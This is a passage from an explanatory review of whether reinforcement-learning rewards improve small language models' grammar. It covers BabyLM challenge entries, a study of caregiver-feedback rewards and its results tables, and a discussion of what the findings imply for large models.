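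Here $\beta$ controls how strongly training concentrates probability on the real token, and is unrelated to the KL penalty. With $\beta = 0$, training uses the ordinary loss, and the reward for a real token with a probability of 0.5 is 2. That reward rises to about 2.3 with $\beta = -0.25$, which makes the model more confident, and falls to about 1.6 with $\beta = 0.5$, which keeps its predictions more varied. In another version, Wu and colleagues directly discouraged very unlikely tokens by giving a small negative reward to every token outside the model's top 100.

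These are rewards in the mathematical sense, but the text supplies the right token every time, so the model doesn't have to find it by trial and error. This method therefore avoids the shortage of information that makes RL from scratch impractical.

In these experiments, the more confident models did better in mathematics after RL, contrary to the common assumption that a more varied model gives RL more to explore. The more varied models lost their variety early in RL, and their responses became much shorter.

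The change had little effect on simpler skills. After 500 billion tokens, 1-billion-parameter models averaged 44.7% on commonsense tests with the ordinary loss, 43.8% with the more confident setting and 44.6% with the more varied one. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to, they scored 53.8%, 51.6% and 53.3% respectively, all close to the 50% expected from guessing.

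## 2025 to 2026: feedback for small models that learn from child-sized data

Researchers who study how children learn language have tested more directly whether rewards improve a model's grammar, which the experiments with rewards during pretraining did not measure. They train a small model by next-token prediction on about as much language as a child hears, then reward it for what it produces. These models still make many mistakes, so there is more for rewards to correct than in a large model.

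### Do children need feedback?

Children talk as well as listen, and the people around them respond. Researchers have argued for decades about whether those responses help children learn grammar. They often cite a 1970 study by the psychologists Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon as evidence that caregivers rarely correct a child's grammar explicitly.

Caregivers might still give children useful information in less direct ways. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi, 2026) describes the idea that children treat ordinary responses as rewards. "Yeah" suggests that a sentence worked, and "huh?" suggests that it didn't. But "huh?" applies to the whole sentence, so a child who said "doggy goed outside" can't tell whether the problem was the verb, the pronunciation or the claim.

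Testing this on children is hard because every child gets many kinds of feedback at once, and withholding one kind for years would be unethical. Researchers can give a language model one kind of feedback without the others.

### The BabyLM challenge

Many of these experiments belong to BabyLM, a yearly challenge to train good language models on a child-sized amount of text. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026), the challenge began in 2023 and usually has a "Strict" track limited to 100 million words and a "Strict-Small" track limited to 10 million. Llama 3 trained on more than 100,000 times the larger limit. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) report that models in the first challenge learned robust grammatical patterns from this much text, though not yet in a way that plausibly resembles how people learn.

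In 2025, the BabyLM organisers added an "Interaction" track, in which a small model could learn from a larger one. Under the rules in *BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), the small model could read at most 100 million words, including anything the larger model wrote for it, and write at most 100 million words itself. It could receive scores or corrections, but not the larger model's probabilities, which would have let it copy the larger model's predictions directly.

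### Rewards learned from caregivers' replies

Liu and colleagues ran the most careful test so far, in three steps.

1. They pretrained a two-layer model on 100,000, 1 million or 10 million words from CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations between children and caregivers. The model saw only the caregivers' speech.
2. They scored the caregivers' real replies for each kind of feedback, then trained a reward model to predict that score from the child's utterance alone.
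3. The language model produced its own utterances, the reward model scored them, and PPO made high-scoring utterances more likely.

They tested four kinds of feedback:

- **Communicative feedback:** whether the caregiver acknowledges the utterance ("okay") or asks for clarification ("what?")
- **Structural alignment:** how far the caregiver reuses the child's sentence structure
- **Semantic contingency:** how close the reply is in meaning to what the child said
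- **Affective feedback:** how warm or approving the reply is

To measure structural alignment, Liu and colleagues label each word with its part of speech and list the adjacent pairs of labels. They count the distinct pairs that both speakers used and divide by the number of distinct pairs in the longer list. If a child says "he is a lion" and the caregiver answers "yes, he is a lion", the child's sentence has three pairs, the reply has four, and they share three, so the score is 0.75. If the child had said "he a lion" and received the same answer, the two sentences would share only the pair for "a lion", and the score would be 0.25.

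The researchers then sampled up to 10,000 utterances from each run and used a classifier designed for child conversation to label each one as grammatical or not. The table shows the estimated change in the probability that an utterance was grammatical, compared with the model before RL. The estimates adjust for utterance length and the number of made-up words.

| Source of the reward | 1 million words of pretraining | 10 million words of pretraining |
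|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | +0.077 | +0.060 |
| Clarification requests | +0.050 | +0.031 |
| Acknowledgments | +0.017 | +0.017 |
| Affective feedback | −0.038 | −0.031 |
| Semantic contingency | −0.092 | −0.061 |

All of these changes except those for acknowledgments were statistically significant. Models pretrained on only 100,000 words gave erratic results and often produced non-words.

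Structural alignment probably helps because competent speakers more often reuse a sentence structure if it is correct, even when they aren't trying to teach. Semantic contingency may do harm because caregivers often repeat a child's mistaken sentence in corrected form. If a child says "he a lion" and the caregiver replies "Yes, he is a lion", the two sentences are very close in meaning, so the mistaken one earns a high reward. The model's ungrammatical utterances after this training included "he a lion".

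The content of the reward must have mattered, because Liu and colleagues used the same training procedure with every reward and two of the rewards made grammar worse. This helps to rule out a simpler explanation for the gains, that RL improved grammar only by concentrating probability on the model's most likely outputs. RL can do this whatever the reward, as the constant-reward experiments in translation showed, and it could improve the grammar of a model that makes random errors.

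None of the four kinds of feedback reliably improved scores on minimal pairs, either on BLiMP or on Zorro, a similar test that uses only words found in CHILDES. The models' output became more grammatical, but they were no better at giving the grammatical sentence of a pair the higher probability.

### A reward that targets grammar directly

Liu and colleagues also tried an idealised reward to see what RL could achieve in principle. They trained a reward model to label the BLiMP and Zorro sentences themselves as grammatical or ungrammatical, then used it to score the language model's utterances. This reward improved both the utterances and the language model's minimal-pair scores.

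The language model was never trained on the test sentences, only on scores for its own utterances, yet its preferences between test sentences improved. This is good evidence that RL can teach a small model some grammar if the reward picks out the right errors.

This result is much weaker evidence that teaching grammar requires RL. The reward model was trained on the test sentences themselves, so its scores were far better targeted than any feedback a caregiver could give. The method also required thousands of labelled sentences, and Liu and colleagues did not compare RL with next-token prediction on the grammatical ones. Renduchintala and Bhatia had used next-token prediction on grammatical sentences, with no reward, to fix several constructions that a small model handled poorly.

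The idealised reward also gave the model the least varied vocabulary of any condition. The model's sample utterances include "there is a horse", "that is a girl" and "that is a chair".

### Rewards for good conversation

In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) tried to improve a model's replies rather than its grammar. They pretrained a 135-million-parameter model on 10 million words of conversation from CHILDES, then trained it further in two ways.

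With DPO, the model learned to prefer a child's real reply to a caregiver over a random reply of the same length. With PPO, it wrote its own replies, which were scored with one of four rewards. Two measured how closely the reply matched a larger model's reply, in wording or in meaning. The third was a quality score from a chat model, and the fourth was based on the probability the larger model assigned to the reply.

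| Test | Before | After DPO on real replies | After PPO (range for four rewards) | Organisers' baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 56.1 | 55.6 | 55.1–56.4 | 72.2 |
| Zorro | 65.5 | 64.8 | 62.5–65.2 | 77.7 |
| Telling a real reply from a random one | 64.3 | 68.4 | 60.6–63.7 | 58.1 |
| Keeping track of objects | 30.7 | 32.7 | 16.2–36.0 | 28.1 |

The model was far below the baseline on grammar before any feedback, so the rewards did not cause that gap. The baseline had trained on the full BabyLM collection, which is ten times larger than the model's training data and includes books, subtitles and encyclopedia articles. The rewards didn't close the gap. DPO improved only the skill targeted by its training pairs, and PPO made the model slightly worse at that skill.

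Padovani and colleagues did not search extensively for good training settings, and PPO was sometimes unstable. When the reward was the chat model's quality score, it fell steadily from about step 3,000. Their result alone would be weak evidence that such rewards can't improve grammar, but they list several earlier studies with the same result. They also describe a more favourable study, in which a small model learned vocabulary better when it compared its attempts with those of a more advanced model. The small model received examples as well as rewards, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of RL.

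### Rewards for telling stories

In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2 on ten passes through 90 million words. They then had it continue the opening of a fairy tale 331,200 times. Llama 3.1 8B scored each continuation from 0 to 3 for readability, coherence and creativity, and GPT-2 also received a small bonus for length.

This reward included grammar, because the instructions for scoring readability specified 0 for "frequent and severe grammar errors" and 3 for correct grammar. The model's BLiMP score still barely changed, from 77.52 to 77.53. Readability was also the hardest of the three qualities to improve.

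Several choices in pretraining affected grammar more than the reward did. The organisers' GPT-2 scored 74.9 on BLiMP after next-token prediction. It had the same design as the model from Mayer Martins and colleagues, but was trained on slightly more text, with a different learning rate, batch size and random seed.

The largest improvement was in entity tracking, which tests whether a model can follow objects as they move between boxes. The score rose from 30.3% to 33.1%, compared with 20% for guessing. The gain is plausible because a story also requires keeping track of people and things, but it comes from one training run. In Padovani and colleagues' experiments, the score on the same test fell to 16% or rose to 36% depending on the reward, so a change of 3 points is hard to interpret.

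Mayer Martins and colleagues conclude that 1 million words of RL improved storytelling as much as 410 million additional words of pretraining. After RL, a model pretrained on 90 million words scored an average of 2.3 out of 9, more than a model pretrained on 500 million words scored before RL. But the teacher that gave these scores also provided the reward during RL, so the first model had already been trained to score well with it. The 1 million words also include only what the model read during RL. It wrote about 20 million more, and RL took twice as much computing time as pretraining on 900 million words.

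The stories were still poor. About two thirds of the way through RL, the model with the most pretraining wrote "there lived an unquenchable king. But cannot the words wear off".

RL also needed a model that could already write somewhat. A model pretrained on 20 million words learned to write longer stories, but the stories still scored close to zero. Mayer Martins and colleagues estimated that feedback becomes useful only after between 20 and 50 million words of pretraining. Liu and colleagues' rewards had clear effects after only 1 million words, probably because a short, simple utterance is much easier to get right than a story.

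### Rewards for being understood

People mostly talk to be understood, so successful communication might be a more natural reward than a teacher's score. Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, tested this with a game for two models. The speaker summarizes a passage, and the listener answers a question about the passage after seeing only the summary. The speaker's reward depends on how well the listener's answer matches the correct one.

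Stöpler and colleagues first checked whether this reward contains any information about grammar. The more they shuffled the words within each sentence of a passage, the less accurately the listener answered. But removing all very common words, such as "the" and "of", made only a small difference. A listener can work out where the keys are from "keys kitchen table" almost as well as from a full sentence.

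They then trained a speaker almost from scratch, starting with several rounds of next-token prediction and then alternating between prediction and the game. The reward did not rise in any of the four runs, and the speaker's output became nonsense.

Starting from a fully pretrained model worked better. The speaker earned more reward, but largely by lengthening its summaries from about 50% to more than 70% of the passage's length. When the researchers penalized length heavily, the speaker left out grammatical words, as in a telegram, and became worse at judging which sentences were acceptable. No version improved the speaker's grammar.

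This was a fairly weak test. The pretrained model scored close to chance on BLiMP before RL, so the benchmark may not suit that type of model, and RL lasted only 240 steps. The telegraphic summaries are more informative, because they show that a reward for being understood can discourage grammatical writing when the message is clear without it.

### How the Interaction track compared

In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) named the storytelling model the winner of the Interaction track, but judged that interaction was not yet as effective as simply pretraining on natural text. The table compares the winner with several models from the Strict track, which had the same word limit. Higher scores are better on every measure. Human-likeness covers tests such as predicting reading times.

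| Model | Language tasks | Human-likeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storytelling model, after RL | 54.4 | 20.8 | 37.6 |
| Organisers' baseline with teacher's corrections | 54.1 | 20.4 | 37.3 |
| GPT-2, next-token prediction only | 55.4 | 17.1 | 36.2 |
| BLaLM, a Strict-track model | 54.4 | 23.6 | 39.0 |
| GPT-BERT, the organisers' best Strict baseline overall | 62.7 | 24.2 | 43.5 |

Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) state in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that no Interaction entry outperformed the models in the Strict track. The storytelling model had a higher overall score than the two Strict-track winners, which scored 36.6 and 35.5, but BLaLM scored higher still.

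The models in these rankings differ in much more than feedback, so the rankings are not a controlled test of rewards. GPT-BERT's large lead comes from a different network design and from learning to fill in missing words as well as predict the next one. The Interaction track also had only four participants. The closest comparison is between the storytelling model and plain GPT-2, which have the same design and similar scores.

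For 2026, the organisers closed the Interaction track and instead allowed feedback from a teacher in the two Strict tracks. Entrants in the larger Strict track can use up to 100 million rewards.

### Is better speech the same as better grammar?

Liu and colleagues leave open whether their models learned grammar or only changed how they generate text. A model can make fewer errors without learning anything new, in at least two ways.

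First, the model can become more consistent. A model that already prefers "he is a lion" to "he a lion" can leave out "is" less often while its score on that minimal pair stays the same.

Second, the model can stick to sentences it finds easy. Suppose half of a model's sentences follow a simple pattern that it gets right 95% of the time, and the other half are harder and it gets them right 50% of the time. If RL makes it use the simple pattern 80% of the time, the share of its sentences that are grammatical rises from 72.5% to 86%, though it is no better at either kind. That rise of 13.5 points is bigger than Liu and colleagues' largest gain, which was 7.7 points. After training for structural alignment, their model's grammatical samples include "he is a turtle", "i am a monkey" and "you are a good boy", but it also produced the ungrammatical "we are a good boy". Adjusting for utterance length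 doesn't rule out this explanation, because easy and hard sentences can be equally long.

The minimal pairs could also have missed real learning. They mostly test classic problems from linguistics, which overlap only partly with the mistakes that children and small models make when they talk. A model that never attempts a complicated question also gets no feedback on one, so its score on such questions will probably change little. Liu and colleagues suggest building new tests around the errors that children and models make.

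Fewer errors are a real improvement for someone who wants a model to write correctly, whatever the cause. But the caregiver experiments are not enough to show that rewards teach new rules of grammar. A model that had learned a general rule should also apply it to sentences it didn't produce itself, and only training with the idealised reward produced that result.

### Do the results apply to large models?

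Small models are useful here because researchers can control all their training data and their grammar has obvious room to improve. But experiments on them can't show everything that RL might do for a large model. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on so little text can't reliably learn a task from examples in a prompt, so researchers can't use prompts to test whether a small model has abilities it doesn't normally show. In large models, post-training made the most difference to such abilities. Liu and colleagues also tested only one network design, with a vocabulary of at most 5,000 words.

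These models may have failed to improve on minimal pairs partly because they are weak. A larger model produces a wider range of constructions, so a reward could affect more of its grammar. The model could also make better use of a precise reward like the idealised one.

The improvement in speech, however, would probably be smaller in a large model, because a large model makes fewer errors for RL to penalize. If a small model makes a grammatical error in 30% of its sentences, a group of 16 sentences will almost always contain both correct and incorrect ones. If a large model makes an error in 0.1% of its sentences, only about 1.6% of such groups will contain an error, and the rest provide no information about grammar.
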